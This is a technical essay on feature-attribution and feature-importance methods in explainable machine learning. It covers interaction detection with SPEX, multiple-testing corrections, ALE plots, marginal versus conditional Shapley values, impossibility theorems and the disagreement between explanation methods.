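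SPEX handles about 1,000. It hides different sets of words, queries the model on each masked text, and writes the output as a sum with one term for every combination of words:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| × F(T)

S is the set of visible words and F(T) is the strength of combination T. A text of 1,000 words has 2^1000 terms, so the method relies on sparsity. Nearly all the terms must be close to zero, and the large ones must involve only a few words.

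The search for the large terms uses ideas from error-correcting codes. Kang and colleagues choose the masks so that the terms add together in 256 bins. If large terms are rare, many bins contain only one. The researchers then shift the masks in a planned sequence. Each shift either reverses the sign of the large term in such a bin or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words belong to the term, so the sequence of signs identifies those words. This takes about 20,000 queries for 100 features. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so 1,000 features need about 30,000.

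In tests by Kang and colleagues, the recovered terms predicted the model's output on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that score words separately. The researchers also examined why OpenAI's GPT-4o mini failed on a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that the combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever" contributed to it, which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the problem.

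The comparison with human judgement is weaker evidence. On questions that require facts from several articles, SPEX's combinations overlapped with the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked only a set of sentences, not how those sentences combine. The overlap shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but it can't confirm the combinations that the method is designed to find.

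*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of queries to about a tenth by also assuming hierarchy, which means that when a combination of inputs matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. In samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, removing one input from an important combination left another important combination more than 80% of the time on average. These samples were inputs that SPEX could already reconstruct well, so they are weaker evidence about inputs where SPEX fails. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees, which learn hierarchical patterns easily, to the model's outputs on masked inputs and then extracts the terms from the trees. It predicted those outputs about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear model. Running time fell by a factor of about three to five, which is less than the reduction in queries.

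Butler and colleagues report that SHAP scores predict masked outputs worse than guessing the average output does. The sparse linear model is the fairer comparison, because Shapley values were designed to divide up the difference in output between the full input and the baseline, not to predict outputs for partial inputs.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also fit trees to the model's outputs, but their method, ProxySHAP, extracts the interaction scores faster and can correct for what the trees missed. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and remained usable with thousands of features. Without the correction, any error in the trees stays in the scores, but the correction has its own sampling error. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, the number of queries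 should be much larger than p^(k−1), where p is the number of features and k is the size of the largest combination scored. For 1,821 features, that means far more than 1,821 queries for pairs and far more than 3.3 million for triples.

How often the assumptions hold is an empirical question. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) used SPEX with 100,000 queries and found that relatively few terms, mostly small combinations, reproduced the scores of protein designs well. Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail without sparsity, and Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their trees do badly on sparse functions without hierarchy. Both teams also say that combinations are hard to read. ProxySPEX keeps about 200 terms for one prediction, and a list that long is even harder to read when it includes combinations.

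### Features that look important by chance

A score can describe the model accurately and still reflect only noise in the training data. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 features that had no connection with the outcome. SHAP correctly gave some of the features clearly non-zero scores, because the model had fitted noise and did use them. Permutation importance, which measures how much the prediction error rises when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases, showed that none of the features helped on new data.

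To find out which features carry real information, researchers test whether each feature's importance is greater than zero. At the usual 5% level, a test wrongly flags an irrelevant feature one time in 20. With 50 irrelevant features and independent tests, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. With 1,821 irrelevant features, about 91 would be wrongly flagged on average.

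The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,821 features, each feature's p-value must fall below 0.05/1,821, or about 0.00003, which keeps the probability of even one false finding below 5%. This stricter threshold also makes the tests miss more real effects. If a feature's true effect is three times the standard error of its estimate, an ordinary two-sided test would detect it about 85% of the time, but the corrected test would detect it only about 12% of the time.

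Molnar and colleagues ran a simulation with between 2 and 1,000 features. Only two of them affected the outcome:

Y = 2·X1 + 2·X2² + noise

For each number of features, they trained a random forest (an ensemble of 500 decision trees) on one sample and tested the importances on another with PIMP, a significance test for permutation importance. PIMP found X1 and X2 every time. Without correction for multiple testing, the number of irrelevant features that also passed grew considerably as they added more features. At 1,000 features, a test at the 5% level should pass about 50 irrelevant ones by chance. With the Bonferroni correction, the number that passed grew only modestly.

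Even modest growth in false findings is a little surprising, because an exact test would produce fewer than 0.05 on average at any number of features. The test may be slightly too lenient in high dimensions. The simulation also favours the correction, since both real effects were strong enough to remain significant after it. It shows the danger of not correcting, but it doesn't measure how many weaker effects the correction would miss.

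A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. At a rate of 10%, a list of 100 features would contain about ten false ones on average, although nobody would know which. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts every feature up to the last one whose p-value is at most its rank × 0.10 / 1,821. The feature in 100th place could then pass with a p-value of 0.005, about 200 times the Bonferroni threshold.

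Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without p-values. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Generate an artificial copy of every feature. The copies have the same statistical relationships with one another and with the other features as the originals, but carry no extra information about the outcome.
2. Train a model on originals and copies together.
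3. Subtract each copy's importance from its original's. For an irrelevant feature, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative.
4. Choose a cut-off, and use the number of large negative differences to estimate how many of the large positive ones are false.

Suppose 60 features score above the cut-off and five score below the negative of the cut-off. The estimated share of false findings is then (5 + 1)/60, or 10%, with the 1 added as a safety margin.

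Knockoffs require no assumption about how the features affect the outcome, but they require the joint distribution of the features. With 1,821 features, even the simplest version has to estimate 1.66 million correlations. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* argues that the necessary conditions fail in most realistic cases. The procedure also trains a new model on 3,642 columns, so its findings are about which features are related to the outcome and may not describe the original model.

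### A list too long to read

Even if the scores are accurate and the chance findings are gone, a list of thousands takes a long time to read. Molnar and colleagues use the PhoneStudy data as an illustration, where the task is to predict personality traits such as conscientiousness from 1,821 features of people's smartphone use. Reading the list once, at ten seconds per score, would take about five hours. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue that even dozens of ranked features overload readers, because working memory holds about seven items and readers can't take in a table row at a glance.

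The usual remedy is to show only the ten largest scores. This works when a few features dominate, but in the PhoneStudy data the effects of single features were small or non-linear. Suppose ten features contribute 1 point each and the other 1,811 contribute 0.02 each. The ten add up to 10 points and the rest to about 36, so the list would omit nearly four fifths of the total. A line at the bottom with the sum of the omitted scores would reveal this. It should total positive and negative scores separately, since they can cancel.

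The order of the list is uncertain too. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) notes that confirming a whole ranking means comparing every pair of features, and correcting for so many comparisons leaves little power to detect real differences. For 1,821 features, the Bonferroni threshold for each comparison would be about 0.00000003. Some sampling algorithms are designed to find only the top k features, but their guarantees depend on the gaps between the true scores, which nobody knows in advance. One of these algorithms can include a feature from outside the true top k if its score is close enough to theirs.

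Grouping keeps the small effects by adding them together. Researchers sorted the PhoneStudy features into categories of behaviour, such as app usage, music consumption and overall phone usage. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, define the importance of a group G as:

importance of G = error with all columns of G shuffled together − error on the original data

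The shuffling moves each person's values for the whole group as a block, which keeps the relationships within the group intact. Shuffling features together matters a lot when they overlap. Suppose ten columns are copies of one measurement with a variance of 1, the outcome equals that measurement, and the model predicts the average of the ten columns. Shuffling one column raises the mean squared error by only 0.02, because the other nine still contain the information. The ten separate scores add up to 0.2, but shuffling the group together raises the error by 2. In a list of single features, all ten copies might fall below the cut-off, even though they are the only inputs the model uses.

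Grouping inputs also makes attribution scores easier to compute and test. Ten groups have 1,024 subsets, so computing exact Shapley values for the groups is feasible, and a Bonferroni correction for ten tests lowers the significance threshold only from 0.05 to 0.005.

But a group's score doesn't show how many of its features are necessary, or whether they raise or lower the prediction. In the example, the group could score 2 whether all ten columns were necessary or nine were redundant. Knowing that app usage matters for conscientiousness doesn't tell the reader whether conscientious people use more of some apps or fewer of others. Au and colleagues address this by plotting the average prediction against a weighted combination of a few features from the group, but the reader then has to work out what the combination means.

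The group also has to be meaningful. "App usage" is, because someone chose the category for its meaning. An algorithm that groups correlated columns might combine night-time calls with battery level and the number of photos, and a score for that group would have no obvious interpretation. Molnar and colleagues consider interpreting such groups purposeless.

Feature selection shortens the list of attribution scores by reducing the number of features in the model. Greedy forward selection starts with no features, trains a model with each candidate added in turn, keeps the feature that gives the best predictions, and repeats until the predictions stop improving. Choosing ten of 1,821 features this way means training about 18,000 models, so Au and colleagues selected groups of features instead. They repeated the selection on different subsamples of the data and found that the app usage and overall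 phone usage groups together were usually enough for the prediction.

That result is easy to remember, but the groups left out may still be relevant. If music consumption contained much of the same information as app usage, the procedure would leave it out after selecting app usage, and a slightly different sample might reverse the choice. Repeating the selection on different samples shows how often the choice reverses. The model built on the selected groups is also a new model, so an explanation of it may not apply to the original model with 1,821 features.

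### Why heat maps look readable

A heat map of a 224-by-224-pixel image shows a score for each of its 50,176 features, yet people can look at it without feeling overwhelmed. Karolczak and Stefanowski attribute this to human vision, because people see a million pixels at once as one recognizable object but have to read a 500-column row value by value.

Viewers can group the pixel scores by eye because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. They recognise a bright patch as "the dog's head" without any calculation. If the same 50,176 scores appeared in random order, the map would be as unreadable as the PhoneStudy list.

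Grouping pixels by eye has the same problems as grouping them by algorithm, and they are harder to notice. Looking only at the bright areas is like reading a top-k list, because both leave out the small scores. Suppose that 500 pixels in a bright patch score 1 each and the other 49,700 or so score 0.02 each, which is almost invisible. The patch adds up to 500 and the faint background to about 994, so a reader who looks only at the patch misses most of the total.

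The viewer also has to work out why a highlighted region mattered to the model. A bright patch on a dog's head doesn't reveal whether the model used the shape of the ears, the colour of the fur or the edge against the background. A map with one score per pixel also doesn't show how parts of the image act in combination. For a picture that a model described as a dog playing with a basketball, Kang and colleagues' SHAP map highlighted both the dog and the ball, but only SPEX showed that patches of the two together contributed much more than the sum of their separate effects. In the chest X-ray study, the maps marked the location of the laterality labels, but a person had to recognize the labels and know that they contain no information about the lungs.

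## What if an explanation rests on inputs that never occur?

Most of the methods described so far change some features of a case, leave the others alone, and record the model's output. The altered case may be impossible. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a model that uses a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. Lowering the age far enough without changing the licence produces a child with a driving licence. The training data contain no such case, so the model was not trained to give a sensible output for it.

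Explanations can rest on impossible inputs whenever features depend on one another, and the problem gets worse with more features because each altered value can conflict with more of the others. Suppose that giving an applicant somebody else's age has a 10% chance of clashing with each related feature, independently. With one related feature, 90% of the altered applicants are still possible. That share falls to 12% with 20 related features and 0.5% with 50. Shapley values are more prone to this problem than ICE curves because, on average, they take half the features from the applicant and half from the baseline. With 1,821 features, an even split between two people creates about 829,000 pairs of values that come from different people.

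### A model that is sensible only on real cases

Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are always equal in the data and spread evenly between −1 and 1. They could be one measurement stored in two databases. The model is:

f = x1 + 10(x1 − x2)²

In every real case, the second term is zero and f equals x1, so no test on real data could detect the term.

The ICE curve for x1 of a case with both features at c is v + 10(v − c)², where v is the value put into x1. Only one point on that curve, at v = c, belongs to a case that could occur. The PDP averages these curves. Since x2 averages 0 and its square averages 1/3, the result is:

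PDP for x1 = v + 10v² + 10/3

This is a U-shaped curve with a minimum of about 3.3, although the model never returns more than 1 for a real case.

One repair is to average only over cases that occur, but this can attribute one input's effect to another. A conditional plot, also called an M plot, shows the average output of the real cases whose x1 is close to v. For x1, the plot is the straight line v, which looks right. Because cases with a high x2 also have a high x1, the plot for x2 is the same line, even though the model doesn't respond to x2 near the data.

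Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, compares this fault to a regression that leaves out a relevant variable. He proposes accumulated local effects (ALE) plots instead:

1. Divide the feature's range into short intervals.
2. For each case in an interval, move the feature to the upper end and then to the lower end, with the other features fixed, and subtract the second output from the first.
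3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

As the intervals shrink, this becomes:

ALE for x1 = ∫ (average of ∂f/∂x1 over the cases with x1 = z) dz − constant

The slope for x1 is 1 + 20(x1 − x2), which is 1 on every real case, so the ALE plot for x1 is the line v. The slope for x2 is −20(x1 − x2), which is 0 on every real case, so the ALE plot for x2 is flat. Each difference used in the x2 plot compares two predictions for the same case with only x2 changed, so x1's own contribution cancels out.

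ALE plots also need fewer queries than PDPs. At two queries per case and feature, they need 3.6 million for 1,821 features and 1,000 cases, while PDPs on a 50-point grid need 91 million. ALE plots still query the model at inputs slightly outside the data. With intervals of 0.1, x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.1 and the second term adds at most 0.1, but with intervals of 1 it could add 10. Very short intervals contain few cases, so their averages are noisy.

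The flat line for x2 also describes the model only near real cases. If a clerk entered 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, the model would return 3. The ALE plots would not show this, but the PDP would. Molnar and colleagues note another criticism, that ALE plots can look unintuitive even for simple linear models with interactions.

### The same choice in attributions and importance scores

Shapley values need an output for each set of known features, and so a rule for filling in the unknown ones. The marginal version draws them from the data without regard to the known features. The conditional version draws them from cases that share the known values. Sarpong and Commey state that the two agree only when the features are independent. Permutation importance has the same two versions. For the example, assuming that the true outcome is x1, they give:

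| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values, both features at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values, same case | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 107.3 | 106.7 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0 | 0 |

The marginal Shapley values look ideal only by luck. The calculation uses an output of 6.33 when only x1 is known and 5.83 when only x2 is known, and the excess cancels because the second term treats both features alike. If that term were 10·x1·(x1 − x2), it would still be zero on every real case and the model would return 1 with both features at 1, but the marginal Shapley values would be 4.33 and −3.33.

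*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* reports a similar case with Boston house prices. A linear regression with pairwise interactions accounted for about 92% of the variation in test prices. For a house that the model valued at $6,000, the SHAP value for property tax was $448,000. One altered version of the house had a predicted price of about −$1 million.

The conditional Shapley values split the credit equally because either feature is enough to predict the output. Shuffling either feature to measure permutation importance raises the mean squared error from 0 to about 107, although always guessing the average would give an error of only 0.33. Conditional permutation importance shuffles x1 only among cases with the same x2, which changes nothing. Both features score zero because neither contains information that the other lacks, but a reader could mistake these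 scores for evidence that the model uses neither.

### What happens in trained models

The formula is contrived, but flexible models do behave erratically away from their training data. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated ten features between 0 and 1, and an outcome equal to their weighted sum plus a little noise. Features x1 to x5 had a weight of 1, and the other weights ranged from 0 for x6 to 1.5 for x10. The researchers could set the correlation between x1 and x2, and all the other features were independent.

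With no correlation, permutation importance gave the same ranking for a random forest, a neural network and a linear model. With a correlation of 0.9, it ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5 for the forest and the network, and often above x9, whose weight was 1.2. The linear model's ranking stayed correct because a linear model fitted to the data remains correct outside them when the true relationship is also linear. Larger samples removed the error at low correlations but only reduced it at high ones.

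A smaller simulation shows the cause. The outcome depended only on x1, and x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. A forest predicts by averaging training outcomes. When x1 is high and x2 is low, there are no nearby outcomes to average, so some trees use cases where both features are high and others use cases where both are low. Shuffling x2 moves cases into regions like this with no training data, which changes the predictions and makes x2 appear to matter. When a hundred neural networks were trained on such data, their predictions varied far more away from the data than close to it.

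Hooker and Mentch tried four alternatives. One drew replacement values conditionally on the other features, and the other three trained a new model after deleting, shuffling or conditionally replacing the feature. All four gave much the same ranking. x1 and x2 became less important as their correlation rose, because each could substitute for the other. On bicycle rental data, temperature looked important when they shuffled it in the trained forest, but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling.

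Despite these results, ordinary permutation importance may still describe the forest accurately, because the forest's predictions in the empty corners do change with x2. But the score is misleading about the process that generated the data, and about how the forest handles the inputs it will actually receive.

### Which question should the explanation answer?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the program. Only the numbers cause the output, and changing one leaves the others unchanged, even when the attributes are strongly correlated. They therefore argue that an input's effect should be measured by setting that input and drawing the others from their usual distribution, which is the marginal calculation. Their counterexample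 to the conditional version is a model that returns x1, where x1 and x2 are always equal and each is 0 or 1. When both are 1, x2 receives a conditional Shapley value of 0.25, although the model does not use it.

Rozenfeld points out that, for two features, the conditional values are the average of two causal accounts, one in which x1 influences x2 and one in which x2 influences x1. In the worked example, the first account gives all the credit to x1 and the second gives it all to x2. The average treats a correlation as causation in both directions. He regards the marginal version's faults as practical problems of sparse data or poor extrapolation, which researchers can often at least partly remedy. That seems too hopeful when features are tied exactly. In the worked example, every additional real case would also have x1 equal to x2, so it would provide no information about the second term.

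The case for the conditional version is that people often want to learn about the data, and any one model is a somewhat arbitrary summary of them. The biological test in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* simulated an outcome determined by 40 of 1,000 genes. It used a lasso, a linear model that keeps few features and tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values spread the credit over the group, which helps a biologist choose genes for further tests.

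The same paper presents credit for unused features as a possible advantage. Body mass index received conditional credit in a model of five-year mortality that didn't include it, because it was correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. The same calculation could reveal that a model relies on a sensitive feature, such as race, through proxies. The paper concedes that ordinary correlation analysis can identify proxies too.

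The paper's experiments support the general point more than they settle the dispute. The loan test was almost certain to favor marginal Shapley values, because it set features to their averages, and for a linear model a marginal Shapley value is exactly the resulting change in output. In the gene test, marginal values also spread credit over correlated genes when the model was an elastic net, which spreads weight over such genes during training. A biologist could therefore spread the credit by changing the model instead of the explanation method.

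The rejected loan applicant needs the marginal version to learn what the lender's formula did with her numbers. Neither version is enough to work out what would happen if she earned more, because a higher income would probably also change her debt. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) addresses this by using knowledge of which features influence which to separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. Few users could supply that knowledge for a model with thousands of features.

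### Conditioning needs another model

Conditional explanations avoid impossible cases only if somebody can say which cases are possible, and the data alone are rarely enough to determine that. If each known feature leaves a tenth of the matching cases, 1,000 cases shrink to one after three features. A conditional Shapley value for 1,821 features would need average outputs for cases that match on hundreds of features. In practice, a second model has to generate the missing values or predict the average output without them. Molnar and colleagues warn that the explanation is only as good as this second model, and that conditional sampling is particularly hard with many continuous features.

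In the Boston study, a feature's importance depended heavily on the method used to measure it. For the linear regression, ordinary permutation importance for ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, was about 220. One conditional method gave 0.72 and another, based on knockoffs, gave 54. In theory, both conditional methods estimate the same quantity if a Gaussian copula describes the data, which roughly means that correlations capture all the dependence between features once each is rescaled to a bell curve. Either this assumption fails here or at least one estimate is poor, and the importance scores alone don't show which.

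The assumption can fail badly when one feature depends on another nonlinearly. If x2 is the square of x1, and x1 is distributed symmetrically around zero, their correlation is zero even though x1 determines x2. A sampler that uses only correlations would treat them as independent and create the same impossible cases as before.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, compared many such second models on simulated data with eight features and known conditional Shapley values. Methods that assumed Gaussian or nearly Gaussian data were the most accurate when the data were Gaussian, but notably less accurate on a different distribution. TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables, makes no such assumption and was the best or close to the best in most of their tests on simulated and real data. They used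 few features in order to evaluate every subset exactly, so the results don't show how well TabPFN would do with hundreds.

*Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) uses a more flexible sampler, which draws replacement values from a generative model built from random forests. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) avoids conditional sampling by building on ALE. The Boston study also tested two ALE-based scores on Hooker and Mentch's simulation. One was far from the true values, and the other gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5, as if they were uncorrelated.

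A user can partly check the second model without knowing the correct explanation. The conditional average predicts the model's output from the known features with the lowest possible expected squared error. If one candidate for the second model predicts the outputs for held-out real cases with a lower squared error than another, it is therefore probably closer to that average. This check can rank the candidates, but it doesn't measure how far the best one is from the true average. It also has to cover the sets of known features that the explanation uses, and a Shapley value for a large model uses far too many sets to check them all.

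## Can models that behave differently receive the same explanation?

Models that behave in opposite ways can receive the same explanation, even with only one feature. For example, the model f = x returns 0 for a case at x = 0 and averages 0 over a baseline distribution spread evenly between −1 and 1. SHAP divides the difference between these two values among the features, so x gets a score of 0. It also gets 0 under the models f = −x and f = 0, although raising x slightly increases the output of f = x, lowers the output of f = −x and leaves f = 0 unchanged.

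Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this problem affects a whole class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If the model could be almost anything, these methods can do no better than guessing how it behaves near a given case.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline:

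Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Linearity means that attributions add up when models do. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score is the score its own function would receive. With completeness, this settles the scores of any such model:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the case places no limit on its behaviour farther away, and that the baseline gives some weight to inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Neural networks easily satisfy the first assumption.

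For Shapley values, the proof covers only the marginal version, because conditional scores for correlated features don't separate the way the formula requires.

### Bending a model where nobody is looking

The proof keeps a model unchanged near the case and reshapes it elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value. A simple version adds one term to the opening example:

f = x + k × max(0, |x| − 0.1)

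Between −0.1 and 0.1 the added term is zero, so the model rises with x. Outside that range the term forms the two arms of a V. Its average over the baseline is 0.405k, so the score at x = 0 is −0.405k. That score is −8.1 when k = 20 and +8.1 when k = −20, although the model behaves identically between −0.1 and 0.1 in both cases. Replacing x with −x gives a model that falls over that range but has the same scores at x = 0.

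The same method works separately on each feature of a model with more features. Someone with a model of 1,821 features could add 1,821 such terms and choose every score on the list without changing the output for any input near the case.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know from an attribution whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering no when it is no. A person who ignores the explanation and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. The theorem says that no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better total:

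sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Both quantities are worst cases over all the models in the class. For any model whose output rises near the case, the class contains another whose output falls there and which has the same scores, so any rule based on those scores must treat the two alike. The same argument applies to judging whether the model relies on a feature near the case, and to recourse, which means finding a change that would produce a better outcome.

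### From contrived models to trained ones

The sign of a score can mislead even for ordinary curves, not just for a model that looks artificial because it bends sharply at 0.1. The model 2x² − x returns 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and −0.08 at x = 0.4, so x receives a negative score. But the slope at 0.4 is +0.6, so raising x slightly would raise the output. The sign is misleading for every case between 0.25 and 0.5, and every curve of the form ax^n − x, with a above 0 and n above 1, has a range like this.

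Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on tabular and image data, using attributions for recourse and to detect whether a network relied on a feature. Gradients and LIME did better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients in some of these tests, and in others no method beat guessing.

The experiments matter because nobody had designed these networks to defeat an explanation method. It makes sense that gradients and LIME sometimes did better, because both focus on how the model behaves near the input being explained. Neither is reliable for larger changes to that input, as the gradient's error in the loan model showed. Bilodeau and colleagues find that when the question is precise, querying the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods.

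### How far the result reaches

A worst-case result over a rich class of models has little bearing on a model already known to be simple. If a user knows that a one-feature model is a straight line, they can work out its slope from a single score, unless the case lies exactly at the baseline average, as in the opening example. The theorem applies fully to a user who knows only the model's output and its attributions, which is roughly the position of a person who receives an explanation of a neural network's decision.

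*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader negative result, based on how much a person learns from an explanation. Before seeing the explanation, she knows what kind of function the model is and what it returned for her case. The explanation then rules out every model that would have received a different explanation. The paper calls an explanation informative only if the set of remaining models is less complex than the set she started with, where complexity is measured by how well a set can fit random labels.

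Gradients fail this test as well. If we know only that a model's output changes smoothly, knowing its slope at one point barely restricts what the output can be elsewhere. Counterfactual explanations, such as "with an income of 39 you would have been approved", also fail on smooth functions, and SHAP fails on decision trees of unlimited depth. Günther and colleagues also find that SHAP is informative for trees with few levels, gradients for functions whose slope and curvature stay small, and counterfactuals when there is a limit on how fast the output can change. A developer could also guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the case.

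Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are meaningless without such assurances, which seems too strong. The statement about an income of 39 is correct and answers the applicant's question, even though it reveals almost nothing about the lender's formula as a whole. Their conclusion is fairer for an auditor who hopes to infer a model's general behaviour from a few individual explanations.

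Defenders of Shapley values have a different reply. They say the values are meant to divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features, not to measure local change. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses Shapley values this way and favors completeness because it keeps the scores on roughly the same scale as the model's output. On this reading, a score of −8.1 for the bent model is correct, because the output at x = 0 is 8.1 below the average.

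I think the defenders are entitled to their definition, but users find it hard to keep to. The surgical paper itself says a positive attribution means that the feature generally increases the model's output, which many readers would take to mean that a higher value brings a higher risk. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have gone further and claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. No standard attribution method supports that claim without strong extra assumptions.

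### What the baseline decides

When an attribution divides up the difference between a model's output for a case and its output for a baseline, that difference depends on the choice of baseline. The attribution in the opening example is zero because half of the baseline lies below the case and half above, so the differences cancel. With a single baseline at −0.5, the models x, −x and 0 get scores of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which easily distinguish them.

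The theorem still applies when the attribution uses a single baseline. With a baseline of −0.5, the falling model −x − 2.5 × max(0, |x| − 0.1) scores 0.5, the same as the rising model x. This construction would fail with a baseline within 0.1 of the case, because it doesn't change the model there. But the attribution would then be close to the slope times a very short distance, and would give no information about larger changes in x.

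*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes several Shapley variants that differ in their baseline. One uses a single reference point, and another averages over a distribution of reference points. A third uses a distribution of counterfactuals chosen for each case. For a rejected applicant, these would be similar people whom the model approves.

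Here are the attributions for the rejected loan applicant (income 20, debt 20, one year at her address) against two approved applicants, and against both together:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 20, no debt, five years | 60 | 0 | −40 | −8 |
| Income 40, debt 20, one year | 52 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over both | 56 | −20 | −20 | −4 |

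Each comparison clearly explains to her why one person was approved and she wasn't. Averaging the two makes income and debt look equally important, which they are in neither comparison. A larger distribution of baselines would average many more comparisons into three numbers.

On images, the baseline can hide features altogether. Integrated Gradients multiplies each score by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so against a black image every black pixel scores zero, even in a picture of a black dog. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead. They regard dependence on the baseline as a fault only when researchers don't state which one they used, or present the result as the only possible attribution. This is reasonable for researchers, but readers still have to decide whether the stated baseline matches their question.

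### One prediction, several explanations

People who use these tools are more familiar with the converse problem, in which several methods give different explanations of the same model's output on the same case. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often found disagreements.

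The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. All but one said raw values from different methods are not comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a difference. Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures. The table gives the results for two attributions for the rejected applicant: −35, −15 and −8 against the average applicant, and 0, −40 and −8 against the debt-free one. The top features are the two with the largest absolute scores.

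| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that match in both rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | The order of all the features, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
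| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 1/3 |

The two attributions disagree badly by any of these measures, yet both are exact Shapley values for the same formula. A low score shows that two explanations differ, but it is not evidence that either is wrong.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. One of their datasets, COMPAS, has seven features about criminal defendants, which the models use to predict a risk category for reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases. Sampling error can't explain all of this disagreement, because seven features have only 128 subsets, so the researchers could compute the Shapley values exactly.

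Much of the pattern follows from what the methods calculate. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Methods from different groups disagreed strongly. The first group calculates a rate of change, while the second multiplies a rate by an amount, so there is little reason to expect both to rank features the same way.

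Disagreement was worse on text. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in a news item. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features. Some of that growth is expected by chance, because two random rankings of seven features match at 14% of positions on average, while two random rankings of 44 words, about the average length of a news item here, match at 2%. The type of model also changed between the tabular data and the text.

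On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. The pairs differ in method as well as in the size of the pieces they scored, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but it fits the earlier evidence that grouping inputs makes attributions more manageable.

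### How people choose between them

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, and gradient times input in only 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared, 32% were that an explanation matched intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

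None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. People who choose by intuition favor plausible explanations. Had Ribeiro and colleagues chosen this way, they would have discarded the strange but accurate explanation of their broken newsgroup classifier.

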